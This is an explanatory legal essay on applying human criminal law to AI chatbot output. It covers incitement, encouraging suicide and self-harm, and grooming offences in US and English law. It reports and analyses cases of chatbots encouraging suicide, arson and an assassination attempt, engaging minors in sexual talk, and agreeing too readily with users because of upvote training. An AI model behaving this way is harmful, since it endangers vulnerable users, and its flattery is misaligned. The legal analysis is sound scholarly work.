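# Should the conduct of AI systems be judged by the criminal law that applies to people?

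## What it means to judge an AI system by criminal law

Chatbots and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for a user as well as talk) now produce words and actions that could be crimes if a person produced them, such as sexual talk with a child, encouragement of suicide or help in planning an attack. Some prosecutors, legislators and researchers judge such conduct by the human-comparison test, asking whether the output or action would be a crime if a person had produced it in the same circumstances. Applying the test takes some care, because courts and legislatures built criminal law around human beings, who have bodies and form intentions, and because people use the test for quite different purposes.

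In a hypothetical case, a fifteen-year-old boy talks every night to a companion chatbot, a program that plays the part of a friend or romantic partner. One evening he writes that he wants to burn down the garage of a neighbour who humiliated him. The chatbot replies that the neighbour has it coming, that the boy should stop talking about it and do it tonight, and that it will be proud of him. If a thirty-year-old woman sent him the same reply and meant it, a prosecutor in many US states could charge her before he acted. If he set the fire, she could be guilty of arson too. If the fire killed a lodger asleep above the garage, she could be charged with murder.

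### The parts of a crime

Lawyers reach those answers by breaking a crime into its elements. The *Model Penal Code* is a convenient guide. It is a template that the American Law Institute drafted and many US states have drawn on.

The conduct element (*actus reus*) is what the accused must have done. Under the Code, this means a voluntary act or a failure to do something the accused was physically able and legally required to do. Many offences add a circumstance, such as the age of the victim. The Code defines an act as "a bodily movement", which no chatbot can make, so applying the human-comparison test means imagining that the program has a body. The rule on omissions also matters because many complaints about chatbots concern what was not done. Rinkerman (2026), in *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts*, describes a civil suit, pending in June 2026, over a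 2025 shooting at Florida State University. The plaintiff alleges that ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, had no proper means of passing alarming conversations to a human reviewer. A stranger who heard the same things from the gunman and told nobody would have committed no crime unless they had a special duty to speak.

The mental element (mens rea) is the state of mind that the offence requires. There are four levels of fault, and some offences dispense with fault for at least one element:

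- Purpose means that the result is the person's conscious object. The woman at the keyboard wants the garage to burn.
- Knowledge means awareness that the result is practically certain. She has nothing against the neighbour, but she is sure that the boy will do what she tells him.
- Recklessness means knowing of a serious risk and unjustifiably taking it. She thinks he is probably joking, realises that he may not be, and eggs him on for fun.
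- Negligence means failing to notice a serious risk that a reasonable person would have noticed, where the failure is a gross one. It never crosses her mind that a fifteen-year-old might take her at her word.
- Strict liability requires no fault on the point in question. According to the Crown Prosecution Service's *Secondary Liability*, guidance for prosecutors in England and Wales, certain sexual offences against children under 13 require no proof that the offender knew the child's age.

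Where a statute does not specify the level of fault required, the Code's default is at least recklessness, so negligence is not enough. Awareness of a high probability that a fact is true counts as knowledge unless the person actually believes the contrary, so she cannot escape liability by deliberately not finding out. A mistake of fact can defeat the charge. If she honestly believed the whole conversation was make-believe, she had no purpose of causing a fire. Not knowing that encouraging arson is a crime is ordinarily no defense.

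The level of fault also determines how serious the crime is. Under the homicide provisions reprinted in Open Casebook's *Appendix*, a purposeful or knowing killing is murder, a reckless one is manslaughter, and a negligent one is negligent homicide. A reckless killing is also murder if it shows extreme indifference to human life, and the Code presumes that indifference in an accomplice to arson. This presumption is the basis for the murder charge over the lodger, whose existence the woman may not have suspected.

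Where an offence includes a result, the prosecution must also prove that the conduct caused it. It must show that the result would not have happened without the conduct, that it was the kind of harm the accused intended or risked, and that it did not come about too remotely or accidentally to bear on guilt. A boy's own decision to strike the match makes causation harder to prove, and the defence would ask whether he would have done it anyway.

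Finally, the Code provides defences. It excuses people who acted under threats that a person of reasonable firmness could not have resisted, and people who, because of mental disease, lacked substantial capacity to appreciate that their conduct was criminal or to control it. It justifies force in self-protection and conduct that the actor believes necessary to avoid a greater harm. The human-comparison test should take defences into account, as a trial does. A chatbot that tells a passer-by to smash a car window to free a trapped toddler has encouraged damage to property, but it passes the test because a person who gave that advice would have a defence.

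### Encouragement, help and crimes made of words

The woman never leaves her chair, so her guilt depends on the rules about encouraging and helping others. Incitement, which most US states call solicitation, is urging or encouraging another person to commit a crime. Complicity is liability for helping or encouraging a crime that someone else commits. In *United States v. Hansen* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court explained that solicitation must be intentional and is complete as soon as the encouragement occurs. Aiding and abetting is help given with intent to further an offence, and it requires that someone carry the offence out. Words alone can be enough for either, if the speaker intends a specific unlawful act to follow. Under Hawaii's *Criminal Solicitation* statute, a person can be guilty of solicitation even if the message never arrives.

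In England, Parliament replaced the offence of incitement with three offences of encouraging or assisting crime from 1 October 2008, as the Crown Prosecution Service's *Inchoate offences* sets out. A person can be guilty of these even if nobody commits or attempts the crime, but has a defence if the encouragement was reasonable in the circumstances. Under Crown Prosecution Service guidance on complicity, prosecutors need not show that the encouragement had any effect, so the person who gave it could be complicit even if the boy ignored every word and burned the garage for his own reasons.

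The required state of mind varies by jurisdiction, and the differences could decide cases about AI. Suppose the woman does not care whether the garage burns but is certain that her messages will help cause the fire. Under the Supreme Court's formula, she lacks the required intent. According to the official notes to the *Serious Crime Act 2007*, foreseeing the consequences is also not enough for the first of the English offences, intentional encouragement. The second offence, however, requires only a belief that the crime will be committed, and Washington State's accomplice statute, in the text hosted by Code Publishing, requires only knowledge that one's words or help will promote the crime. A company that knows its product will encourage some crimes, and wishes it would not, looks more exposed under rules that require only belief or knowledge. Even under those rules, knowing that the product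 will sometimes give bad replies is very different from knowing about a particular boy and a particular garage.

Freedom of speech does not block these charges, at least in their core cases. The US Supreme Court holds that the First Amendment does not protect speech that is integral to unlawful conduct. It does protect what lawyers call mere advocacy. Kamens (2025), in *Is Federal Criminal Solicitation Unconstitutionally Overbroad?*, describes the trial in Virginia of a man who had posted dozens of messages that seemed to call for the killing of President Trump. The judge told the jury that the Constitution protects speech that only encourages violence at some indefinite time, but not speech that is directed to imminent lawlessness and likely to produce it. The jury acquitted. Kamens, the man's lawyer, thinks that solicitation should require a serious offer to hire someone or join them in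 the crime. Juries give no reasons, so the verdict does not settle that question. The reply to the boy is very different from a post addressed to the public, because it went to one person and concerned one target on one night.

Words can also be enough to commit a crime that requires no intent. In 2014 Michelle Carter, who was 17, sent messages pressing an 18-year-old friend with a history of suicide attempts to end his life, and he did. According to Justia's *Commonwealth v. Carter*, the trial judge found that her texts and calls, together with her failure to act, had overpowered his will to live, and convicted her of involuntary manslaughter. Massachusetts's highest court upheld the conviction in February 2019, reasoning that the state was punishing "reckless or wanton words causing death" and not words alone (Hudson, 2019, *Free speech is no defense for teen who urged friend*).

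Of the two routes to guilt for speech, incitement requires intent but no resulting harm, while manslaughter by words requires only recklessness, but also a death and proof that the words caused it. Anyone who doubts that a chatbot, or the company behind it, can intend a user's crime will find the manslaughter route more promising. However, *Carter*, the case that supports it, applied one state's law and involved sustained pressure on a vulnerable person.

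### Where a chatbot's reply comes from

The developer, the company that deploys the model and the user all shape what a language model writes. The developer first trains the model on a very large body of text until it predicts well which word, or piece of a word, comes next. As Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) explain in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, people and other AI models then grade its outputs against a specification, a document in which the developer sets out how the model should behave, and further training makes outputs that score well more likely. The deploying company, which may also be the developer, writes instructions that precede every conversation (such as "play a devoted girlfriend"), adds filters and decides who can open an account. The user contributes the latest message and whatever earlier conversation the system has kept. From this input, the model computes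 a probability for each possible next piece of text, the software picks one, and the process repeats until the reply is complete.

Nobody at either company wrote the message about the garage or read it before the boy did. The woman at the keyboard acted, was aware of the risk and had the power to stop. In the chatbot's case, no one person combines all three. An engineer may know that a small share of replies to angry teenagers goes badly wrong, a product manager may have asked for a persona that agrees with everything, and the boy steered the conversation for weeks. Criminal law can find a company guilty through attribution, the rules by which the acts and states of mind of its staff count as the company's own. The *Model Penal Code* allows for corporate defendants, since its word "person" includes a corporation where relevant. But attribution works on what employees did and thought, and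 the chatbot's reply is not an employee's act or thought.

### Criminal and civil law

The neighbour could also sue. In a civil case one party seeks a remedy from another, usually money, and needs to show only that the claim is more likely true than not. A prosecutor must prove every element of the offence beyond reasonable doubt. In cases involving chatbots, this difference would often matter when deciding causation. Jurors who think it 60 per cent likely that the reply led the boy to commit arson should find for the neighbour on that point, but could not convict anyone of an offence that depends on it.

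Civil and criminal liability also differ in purpose. Damages compensate the person harmed, and a company can budget for them. A conviction publicly condemns the defendant as a wrongdoer and can send individuals to prison. Rinkerman gives the example of Gree, a manufacturer whose dehumidifiers caught fire. Gree USA pleaded guilty to failing to tell the American product-safety regulator about the defect, and its $500,000 fine was part of a $91 million criminal resolution with the Gree companies. In June 2025 a judge sent two executives to prison, for 38 and 40 months. Their crimes lay in concealing the hazard from the regulator, which was an offence because there was a legal duty to report it.

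Criminal and civil law overlap in places. The Gree resolution included restitution to victims, which is a form of compensation, and civil courts can award punitive damages for gross negligence. Criminal and civil proceedings can also run side by side on the same facts. Florida's attorney general announced a criminal investigation of OpenAI in April 2026 and filed a civil suit against the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June. When Rinkerman wrote that month, no court had decided liability in either. A defence in one system does not carry over to the other. Under the Code, a justification that defeats a prosecution does not affect any civil remedy, so the passer-by who broke the car window may still owe for the glass.

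### Six uses of the comparison

People who say that AI should answer to the criminal law may have any of six things in mind.

1. The comparison can be a test of whether an output is acceptable at all, as in the 2025 letter from 44 US attorneys general that NAAG (2025), their national association, published. This use requires no trial.
2. It can be a ground for convicting the company under existing offences, which is the possibility that Florida is investigating.
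3. It can be a model for new crimes. A legislature that dislikes the gaps in the old ones can create a supply offence, committed by making or offering a system that produces specified content.
4. Regulators and civil courts can borrow the definition of a crime without convicting anyone. Ofcom's *Illegal Content Judgements Guidance*, from the UK communications regulator, goes through online content offence by offence. In *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature included in its definition of catastrophic risk certain large-scale harms from unsupervised AI conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft "if the conduct had been committed by a human". And in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over the suicide of a 14-year-old, a federal judge in Florida ruled in May 2025 that a mother could rest a negligence claim on the alleged breach of a criminal statute on child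 exploitation. That ruling tested only the pleadings, and the case has since settled.
5. It can be a rule of design. Kolt and colleagues discuss building systems that keep to the legal rules that would bind them if they were human actors, whether or not those rules in fact apply to them. Law-following AI is the version of this idea for agents: they should refuse illegal actions even when someone instructs them to act.
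6. It can be a ground for trying the AI system itself. That would require legal personality, the capacity to hold rights and duties in law and to be sued or prosecuted in one's own name, which AI systems do not now have.

A person can accept one of these uses and reject another. Someone may think the garage reply is plainly unacceptable and want every model trained never to give it, but still oppose a prosecution because no employee had a guilty state of mind. A supporter of new offences may share that objection and conclude that the existing crimes are unsuitable. The sections below cover these uses, after a closer look at how particular offences fit what models produce.

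The uses also differ in how many parts of an offence have to be shown. To convict a company, a prosecutor must prove all of them. A designer or a regulator can often look at the conduct and the circumstances and assume the state of mind. But that assumption can determine whether the conduct counts as a crime. The woman at the keyboard was guilty if she meant her words but innocent if she thought the boy was making up a story, even though the words were the same. The human-comparison test places an imaginary person in the same circumstances without specifying what that person is thinking, so anyone who applies it to an offence of intent has to choose a state of mind for that person and defend the choice.

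## How offences such as grooming, incitement and encouraging self-harm fit model outputs

The exchange about the garage tests only the law of incitement, because nothing in it concerns suicide or sex. Three variations test the other offences. Each keeps the fifteen-year-old boy, the companion chatbot and the late hour, but changes what the chatbot writes. In the first it urges him to end his life, in the second it urges him to injure himself badly, and in the third it starts talking to him about sex.

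Nearly every offence below applies to "a person" or to "whoever" does the act, so a prosecution of the chatbot itself would fail because a chatbot is not a person. *Invisible No More* (McGlynn, McDermott and colleagues, 2026), a report on chatbots and violence against women and girls, explains that "a person" in English law normally includes a company. The term does not include software. Ofcom tells online services that bots "are not alive, so cannot commit offences", and that the services should consider the state of mind of whoever controls the bot. That works for a scripted spam bot but less well here, because Ofcom has in mind a tool that someone programmed for a specific or predefined task, and nobody predefined the chatbot's message to the boy. The human-comparison test avoids this difficulty by putting a person in the chatbot's place, so only the other elements of each offence need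 examining.

### Encouraging suicide and serious self-harm

The *Suicide Act 1961* abolished the crime of suicide in England and Wales but kept an offence for people who encourage it. Under section 2, a person is guilty if they do an act capable of encouraging or assisting another person's suicide or attempted suicide, and intend to encourage or assist it. The offence does not require anyone to die or attempt suicide. The maximum sentence is 14 years, and a prosecution can begin only with the consent of the Director of Public Prosecutions.

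The chatbot's message easily fits the conduct element. Encouragement includes putting pressure on someone, and an "act" includes a course of conduct, so weeks of nightly conversation can count as one act. Guilt then depends on intention. A woman who sent the message would be guilty if she intended to encourage the boy, but not if she thought they were writing a bleak short story together.

The accused's beliefs about the facts also matter. In early 2025 a man experimenting with Nomi, a companion app, told his virtual girlfriend that he was feeling low. The chatbot suggested that he take his own life and encouraged him again when he hesitated, according to Forbes Solicitors' *Encouraging self-harm online* (2025). The man was in no danger, but a person in the chatbot's place could still be guilty, because under section 2A whether an act could encourage suicide depends on the facts as the accused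 believed them to be.

Under the Act, the person encouraged "need not be a specific person", so a prosecutor would not have to show that anyone at the company had heard of the boy. English courts also let a jury find intention where the accused foresaw a result as virtually certain, as McGlynn and colleagues point out. If a company knows that a few of its many millions of conversations will certainly encourage a suicide, it is therefore in a worse position than it would be under an offence that required a known victim. This argument is untested. A jury may infer intention from foresight but does not have to, and the court would first have to accept that running the service was the company's "act".

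Under another provision, someone who arranges for "a person" to encourage self-harm is guilty as if they had done it themselves. This covers the leader of an online group who orders a member to send the messages. It does not cover a company that sets up a chatbot, since the chatbot is not a person. Prosecutors would have to argue that the chatbot is only a tool and that the company sent the messages itself. They also could not use the general offence of intentionally encouraging a crime, because section 51A of the Serious Crime Act 2007, reproduced in Better Regulation's *Exceptions to section 44 for encouraging or assisting suicide or serious self-harm*, prevents that offence from being applied on top of this one.

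California's equivalent, section 401 of its Penal Code, makes it a felony to deliberately aid, advise or encourage another person to commit suicide. The text leaves unclear whether anyone must die for the offence to be committed. In 1988, in a suit by parents who blamed an Ozzy Osbourne song for their son's suicide, a California appeal court read the section as requiring active and intentional participation in the events leading to the suicide. A record sold to the public fell far short of this requirement. An AI companion that exchanges messages with a boy on the night of his suicide is much closer to meeting it, although the need for intent remains a problem.

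Encouraging self-harm that falls short of suicide became an offence across the United Kingdom on 31 January 2024, under section 184 of the *Online Safety Act 2023*. As with suicide, the offence requires an act capable of encouraging or assisting serious self-harm and an intent to encourage or assist it, whether or not any harm follows. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. Serious self-harm means grievous bodily harm, or severe injury in Scotland, but smaller acts that add up to that level count, and so do omissions. A chatbot that encourages a girl to go on starving herself, or a boy to stop taking prescribed medication, could therefore satisfy the conduct element if the likely result is serious enough.

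Section 184 also protects the provider of an internet service "by means of which a communication is sent". Parliament evidently had messaging apps and social networks in mind. A chatbot company might claim the same protection, since the boy receives the reply through its service and the subsection makes no exception for a provider whose own system composed the words. McGlynn and colleagues reject this kind of argument about similar exemptions in other offences, because a chatbot creates the material rather than merely transmitting it.

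Parliament has since chosen wording that favours their view. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* will repeal section 184 and replace it with an offence that exempts a provider only if it does nothing more than provide the service. A company that trained the model and wrote the persona has done more. The Act received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026, but according to Datalaw's *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, a training course for lawyers, many of its offences could not take effect until commencement regulations were made. The self-harm provisions were still not in force in August 2026.

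### Grooming

Two English offences are commonly called grooming, and a sexual exchange between an AI system and a child fits both badly. Section 15A of the Sexual Offences Act 2003, which Parliament added through the *Serious Crime Act 2015*, covers sexual communication with a child. The accused must be a person aged 18 or over who intentionally communicates with a child under 16, does not reasonably believe the child to be 16 or over, and acts "for the purpose of obtaining sexual gratification". The communication must be sexual or be meant to get a sexual message from the child. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Rape and Sexual Offences* explains that the offence applies whether or not the child replies and that the maximum sentence is two years.

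The chatbot's messages meet the conduct element of the offence, since a message counts as sexual if any part of it relates to sexual activity. The requirements about the offender are harder to meet. A chatbot has no age in the relevant sense, and on any ordinary view it gets no sexual gratification. The company's purpose is to keep the boy subscribed. The section does not specify whose gratification counts, but "obtaining" most naturally means the sender's own.

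The same gap exists for people. If the company employed a woman to send the boy exactly the same messages, and she did it purely for her wages, she too would have a defence to section 15A. So even the human-comparison test does not produce a conviction here unless the imagined human is assumed to be seeking sexual gratification.

Section 15, meeting a child following sexual grooming, fits chatbots even less well. An adult commits this offence by communicating with a child under 16 and then meeting the child, travelling to do so or arranging a meeting, with the intention of committing a sexual offence. The earlier messages need not be sexual, and the maximum sentence is ten years. The section is also satisfied if the child sets out to meet the offender, and companion chatbots do invite people to meet them. Reuters reported in August 2025 that a Meta chatbot had invited a retired man to New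 York and that he never returned home. If a chatbot gave the boy an address and he got on a train, that part of the offence would be complete, but there would be no adult who intended to abuse him on arrival.

Of the sexual offences against children, only these two fit so badly. Section 10 of the same Act makes it an offence to cause or incite a child under 16 to engage in sexual activity. It requires intention but no sexual purpose, so the employee working for wages could be convicted under it. Section 10 applies only to adults, but section 13 extends it to offenders under 18, so together they cover people of every age. Section 8, which protects children under 13, does not mention the offender's age. In December 2025 a group of US state Attorneys General (2025) wrote to thirteen AI companies about a chatbot that played a 21-year-old and tried to convince a 12-year-old girl that she was ready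 for a sexual encounter. If the girl had been in England, section 8 would fit that conversation about as well as the Suicide Act fits the conversation about suicide, though personhood and intent would still be in dispute.

The main US federal offence, 18 U.S.C. 2422(b), does not require the speaker to be an adult or to want anything sexual. It applies to anyone who uses the mail or any means of interstate commerce, including the internet, to knowingly persuade, induce, entice or coerce someone under 18 to engage in prostitution or in sexual activity for which "any person" could be charged. An attempt is enough, and the minimum sentence is ten years. Sexual talk alone is not enough, because the aim must be some further activity that is a crime.

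The words "any person" matter for chatbots because they allow the crime to be someone else's. McGlynn and colleagues cite a BBC report that Snapchat's chatbot, My AI, encouraged a user who presented as a 13-year-old girl to plan a romantic trip with an adult man, and advised her on how to make their first time having sex special. The adult's crime would be the illegal activity. A defence lawyer would argue that the chatbot did not persuade the girl if she had already decided to go.

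### Incitement

The garage exchange fits the law of incitement as it stands. Pennsylvania's solicitation statute, which follows the Model Penal Code, applies to a person who commands, encourages or requests another to engage in specific conduct that would be a crime, with the intent of promoting or facilitating that crime. Burning one garage tonight is specific enough, and the offence does not require that anyone actually start the fire.

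The Attorneys General cited this statute and its counterparts in Kentucky and New Jersey when they warned the companies that encouraging someone to shoot up a factory or use drugs is a crime in many states. They said that developers "may be held accountable" for such outputs. Their letter describes at length what chatbots had written but does not discuss intent, which solicitation requires.

Sections 44 to 46 of the Serious Crime Act 2007 contain England's three offences of encouraging or assisting crime. Section 44 requires intention, while section 45 requires only belief. Section 46 covers people who expect to help with one or more of several crimes without knowing which, such as someone who lends a van to a gang. The maximum sentence is generally the same as for the crime encouraged, so it can be life for arson.

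McGlynn and colleagues think section 46 could apply to a chatbot provider only in limited circumstances, though it may seem to fit a general-purpose chatbot, whose developer can be sure that some users will want help with crimes but cannot predict which ones. The section requires belief, which means accepting something as true rather than just suspecting it, and a provider that acted reasonably has a defence. They think it is most likely to apply where a provider knows of documented cases of a chatbot helping with a type of crime, such as stalking, and does nothing. A service built to help stalkers would be an easier case, since its design would be evidence of intention.

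All these offences leave a large gap where someone is merely reckless. If the woman at the keyboard thinks the boy is probably joking but eggs him on anyway, she is not guilty of solicitation in Pennsylvania, because she does not intend a fire. Nor is she guilty under section 44 or 45, because she neither intends a fire nor believes there will be one. She may be guilty of manslaughter if he burns down the garage and kills the lodger, but until then she has probably committed none of the encouragement offences. Recklessness is also what critics most often have in mind when they accuse AI companies of wrongdoing.

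### Offences that depend less on intent

Harassment in England requires no intention. Under the Protection from Harassment Act 1997, it is enough that the accused ought to have known that a course of conduct on at least two occasions amounted to harassment. McGlynn and colleagues describe this test as entirely objective. The offence of controlling or coercive behaviour in an intimate or family relationship has a similar test. McGlynn and colleagues argue that even asking what a chatbot "ought to have known" is at odds with how the machine works. But an objective standard helps with the human-comparison test, because nobody has to invent a state of mind for the imaginary person. The test only requires asking what a reasonable person who had read the same messages would have realised.

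There is some precedent, although from a civil claim, for treating automatically generated words as a company's own conduct. British Gas sent a former customer a series of threatening letters, apparently because of a fault in its computer system, and the Court of Appeal held that the company could be liable for harassment.

The conduct required for these offences doesn't match what happens to the boy. Harassment means tormenting someone, but he looks forward to the messages. Coercive control requires the two parties to be "personally connected", which for a chatbot could only mean an intimate personal relationship. McGlynn and colleagues doubt that a court could or should describe a relationship with a chatbot in those terms. A company that advertises its chatbot as a girlfriend could agree with them in court, but its advertising might make that argument awkward.

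Practising therapy without a licence is a different kind of offence, because a prosecutor does not generally have to prove a wish to hurt the patient. The Attorneys General told the companies that giving mental health advice without a licence is illegal, citing statutes in Arizona, Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Maryland and Kentucky. These laws generally forbid anyone without a licence to practise a regulated profession, though some states require the offender to know that they have no licence. The prosecutor also does not have to find a state of mind in the chatbot and attribute it to the company, because a company that offers a service amounting to therapy is arguably practising therapy itself.

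The dispute therefore becomes whether the conversation counts as therapy. That is easy to argue when a chatbot is marketed as a counsellor, claims qualifications and treats a named disorder. It is harder when a companion chatbot tells a lonely boy it understands how he feels, because friends do the same without a licence. Unlicensed therapy is also unlawful even when the advice is kind and clinically sound, so a conviction would not condemn the company for the shocking part of the exchange, which is what its chatbot told the boy to do.

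### The exchange, offence by offence

The table treats the chatbot as the accused and uses whichever version of the exchange fits the offence. None of these offences clearly requires anyone to come to harm, although the text of California's section 401 leaves this open.

| Offence | Accused | Conduct | Mental element |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encouraging suicide (Suicide Act 1961, s.2) | Person: not met | Act capable of encouraging suicide: met | Intent to encourage: disputed |
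| Encouraging suicide (California Penal Code, s.401) | Person: not met | Advises or encourages: met, if the reply counts as participation | Deliberate: disputed |
| Encouraging serious self-harm (Online Safety Act 2023, s.184) | Person: not met | Electronic message capable of encouraging it: met | Intent to encourage: disputed |
| Meeting a child after grooming (Sexual Offences Act 2003, s.15) | Adult: not met | Earlier communication: met. Meeting, travel or arrangement: not met | Intent to commit a sexual offence: not met |
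| Sexual communication with a child (s.15A) | Adult: not met | Sexual message to a child under 16: met | Sexual gratification: not met. No reasonable belief that he is 16: disputed |
| Inciting a child to sexual activity (s.10) | Adult: not met | Incitement: disputed, since talk about sex may not be enough | Intent: disputed |
| Enticing a minor (18 U.S.C. 2422(b)) | "Whoever": not met | Persuasion to a criminal sexual act: disputed | Knowledge: disputed |
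| Encouraging crime (Serious Crime Act 2007, s.44) | Person: not met | Act capable of encouraging arson: met | Intent: disputed |
| The same, with belief (s.45) | Person: not met | As above: met | Belief that he will do it: disputed |
| The same, several crimes (s.46) | Person: not met | Several possible crimes: not met, since only one is in view | Belief that at least one will happen: disputed |
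| Solicitation (Pennsylvania) | Person: not met | Encourages specific conduct: met | Intent to promote the crime: disputed |
| Unlicensed therapy (various states) | Person: not met | No licence: met. Practice of therapy: disputed | Varies by state: disputed |

"Disputed" in the last column mostly reflects the choice described in the opening section. If the chatbot were a woman who meant every word, the entries on intent, knowledge and belief would change to "met", and if she thought it was all a game, they would change to "not met". For the entries for sections 15 and 15A to change to "met", she would also need a sexual motive.

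Every entry under "Accused" is "not met" for a chatbot, but for a company the answer would vary by offence. A company can be the "person" in most of them, but it is hard to see how it could be "a person aged 18 or over", a phrase McGlynn and colleagues treat as an implicit exemption for chatbot providers. So a grooming charge would fail against the company as well as the chatbot, whatever the company's executives knew.

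### People who did it with words

Courts have convicted people of offences such as grooming, incitement and encouraging self-harm that were carried out entirely by phone or computer. The cases show which parts of the conduct counted.

Prosecutors charged Michelle Carter with manslaughter because Massachusetts had no statute against encouraging suicide. For weeks, she had sent a friend texts pressing him to kill himself. One night in July 2014, he broke off his attempt and told her by phone that he was frightened. She told him to go back, and she called neither the police nor his family, though she knew what was happening. The judge, who sat without a jury, convicted her for her conduct that night rather than for the weeks of messages. He reasoned that her friend, by stopping, had broken the chain of events he himself had started, and that her instruction, followed by her failure to get help,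 had caused his death. The judge sentenced her to two and a half years, with 15 months to be served and the rest suspended.

Carter argued that the state had punished her for speech. The state's highest court rejected that defence because she had committed manslaughter through her words. It kept the ruling narrow, leaving general discussion of suicide and honest talk with someone facing the end of their life protected. The US Supreme Court declined to hear her appeal in January 2020.

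Proof would often be easier in a chatbot case than it was in *Carter*. No one recorded the decisive phone call, and the main evidence of what Carter had said was a message she sent to another friend weeks later, whereas a chatbot company may hold every word of the conversation. Carter's failure to get help is harder to compare with a chatbot's conduct. She had a phone and could have called someone, but whether a chatbot could have raised the alarm depends on whether its developer designed it with any means of doing so.

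In 2014, *State v. Melchert-Dinkel* narrowed a Minnesota law that applied to anyone who intentionally "advises, encourages, or assists" another in taking their own life. William Melchert-Dinkel, a nurse in the state, had posed online as a suicidal young woman, befriended people who were thinking of suicide and entered into false suicide pacts with them. Two of them died, a man in England in 2005 and an 18-year-old student in Canada in 2008. A judge convicted him under the law, but the Minnesota Supreme Court struck out "advises" and "encourages". It reasoned that because suicide was not a crime in Minnesota, speech encouraging it was neither integral to a crime nor incitement to lawless action, and the state could not ban it merely because it was repugnant. The court upheld the ban on assisting and accepted that a person can assist with words alone, for instance by giving instructions.

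When the case went back to the trial court, the judge found that Melchert-Dinkel had assisted the man's suicide and had attempted to assist the student's. Melchert-Dinkel served 178 days in jail. An appeal court later overturned the conviction for the attempt.

The two rulings don't formally conflict, since one concerned manslaughter and the other a ban on certain kinds of speech, but they suggest different results for chatbots. California's section 401 uses the verbs "advises" and "encourages", which Minnesota's court rejected, and a defendant in California would surely cite that ruling. Under the Minnesota approach, a reply telling the boy that he should end his life would be protected if a person sent it, while practical information about how to do so would not be. US criminal law, used as a standard for chatbots, may therefore permit some of the cruellest outputs and forbid some that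 only give facts.

England has no equivalent constitutional barrier, which makes prosecution much simpler, as the case of Tyler Webb shows. Webb, from Loughborough, used the messaging app Telegram to urge a vulnerable woman to harm herself and then to end her life. According to Olliers' *A Legal First Under the Online Safety Act*, he was the first person in the country charged under section 184. He pleaded guilty in May 2025 to one count of encouraging serious self-harm and one of encouraging suicide, and Leicester Crown Court sentenced him that July. Forbes Solicitors describe his messages as disturbingly persistent and clear, which left little room to dispute his intent. A later defendant, in a case involving children and multiple online identities, received 20 years. The maximum sentence under section 184 is five years, so most of that term must reflect other offences.

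Webb pleaded guilty, so the court did not have to decide how far the section extends. His case does show that prosecutors will use it when the defendant only typed and talked online, and when the person encouraged survives. In both respects it is closer to the chatbot cases than *Carter* is.

### The chatbot that encouraged an assassin

In *R v Chail*, a chatbot had encouraged the defendant's crime. On Christmas Day 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail, aged 19, climbed into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow, meaning to kill Queen Elizabeth II. Earlier that month he had created a companion called Sarai on the app Replika. He exchanged more than 5,000 messages with it and told it that he was an assassin. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (Krook, 2025) reports that the chatbot reassured him that he was not mad, that he would succeed, and that they would be "together forever" afterwards.

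Prosecutors charged only Chail. He pleaded guilty to an offence under the Treason Act 1842, to making threats to kill and to possessing an offensive weapon, and in October 2023 Mr Justice Hilliard sentenced him to nine years, starting in a secure hospital. The messages served as evidence about Chail, who had been psychotic at the time. No court considered whether the messages themselves were criminal.

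A human friend who knew of Chail's plan and sent him the same replies as the companion app, meaning them, could have been prosecuted too. Chail had looked for jobs that would bring him near the royal family before he ever opened the app, but that would not have helped her, because English law does not require proof that encouragement made any difference. Her best defence would have been that she thought it was all fantasy. That defence is plausible with a companion app, because the entire relationship is make-believe that the user has requested.

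The only people behind Sarai were at Luka, the company that makes Replika, and nothing suggests that any of them knew of Chail or wanted the Queen dead. McGlynn and colleagues quote Replika's explanation of why its chatbot can go along with such things: users upvote replies that agree with them, the model learns from the votes, and it "may start agreeing too much with users' statements". A company that knows this and keeps selling the product may be reckless, but recklessness is not enough for the encouragement offences in this section.

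## The case for prosecuting the company under existing law

Unlike a chatbot, the company behind it can stand trial, and some American prosecutors want to charge it. If the companion company paid a woman to send the boy the message about the garage, nobody would think it strange to charge the company as well as her. Supporters of prosecution argue that the law should treat the company the same way when it uses software instead. They also think prosecutors can act without new legislation, since manslaughter, solicitation and complicity are already crimes that a company can in principle commit.

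### Two letters from attorneys general

On 25 August 2025 the attorneys general of 44 US states and territories wrote to the chief executives of thirteen AI companies. Their letter, which NAAG published, followed the disclosure of internal Meta rules that let chatbots flirt with children. The attorneys general wrote that AI assistants were engaging in conduct that "appears to be prohibited by our respective criminal laws". They added that conduct that would be unlawful or criminal if humans did it "is not excusable simply because it is done by a machine".

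They cited no criminal statute, and the one legal obligation they described was to children "as consumers", which belongs to civil law. Their closing warning, "If you knowingly harm kids, you will answer for it," was also narrower than the sentence about machines because it covered only harm done knowingly. Knowledge is a mental element, so a prosecutor would have to prove that somebody had it.

In their second letter, dated 9 December 2025, the Attorneys General cited the statutes missing from the first and listed four kinds of chatbot conduct that they thought were criminal or otherwise illegal.

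| Conduct | Authorities cited | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Encouraging someone to commit a crime | Pennsylvania, 18 Pa.C.S. 902; Kentucky, KRS 506.030; New Jersey, 2C:5-1 | The first two require intent that the crime happen; the third is a statute on attempts |
| Coercing someone into suicide | New Jersey, 2C:11-6; *Commonwealth v. Carter* | New Jersey requires purposely aiding the suicide; *Carter* turned on a death that the words had caused |
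| Corrupting a minor by encouraging a sexual offence | Pennsylvania, 18 Pa.C.S. 6301(a); Kentucky, KRS 530.060; New Jersey, 2C:24-4 | Pennsylvania's applies to people aged 18 or over, Kentucky's to parents, guardians and others with custody |
| Giving mental health advice without a licence | Licensing laws in Arizona, Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Maryland and Kentucky | Whether the conversation counts as therapy |

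Like the English grooming offences, the Pennsylvania and Kentucky statutes in the third row are hard to apply to a company, which is neither an adult nor a carer in any ordinary sense.

The December letter may matter more as evidence than as legal analysis. It described chatbots that had encouraged violence, drug use and suicide, and it went to the companies' legal representatives. A company that received it would struggle to convince a jury a year later that it had not known of the risk. The Attorneys General also asked for sixteen safeguards and a reply by 16 January 2026. One safeguard was for each company to name the executives responsible for harmful flattery and delusion in its model's outputs, which would help a prosecutor looking for an individual to blame.

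### The Florida State University shooting

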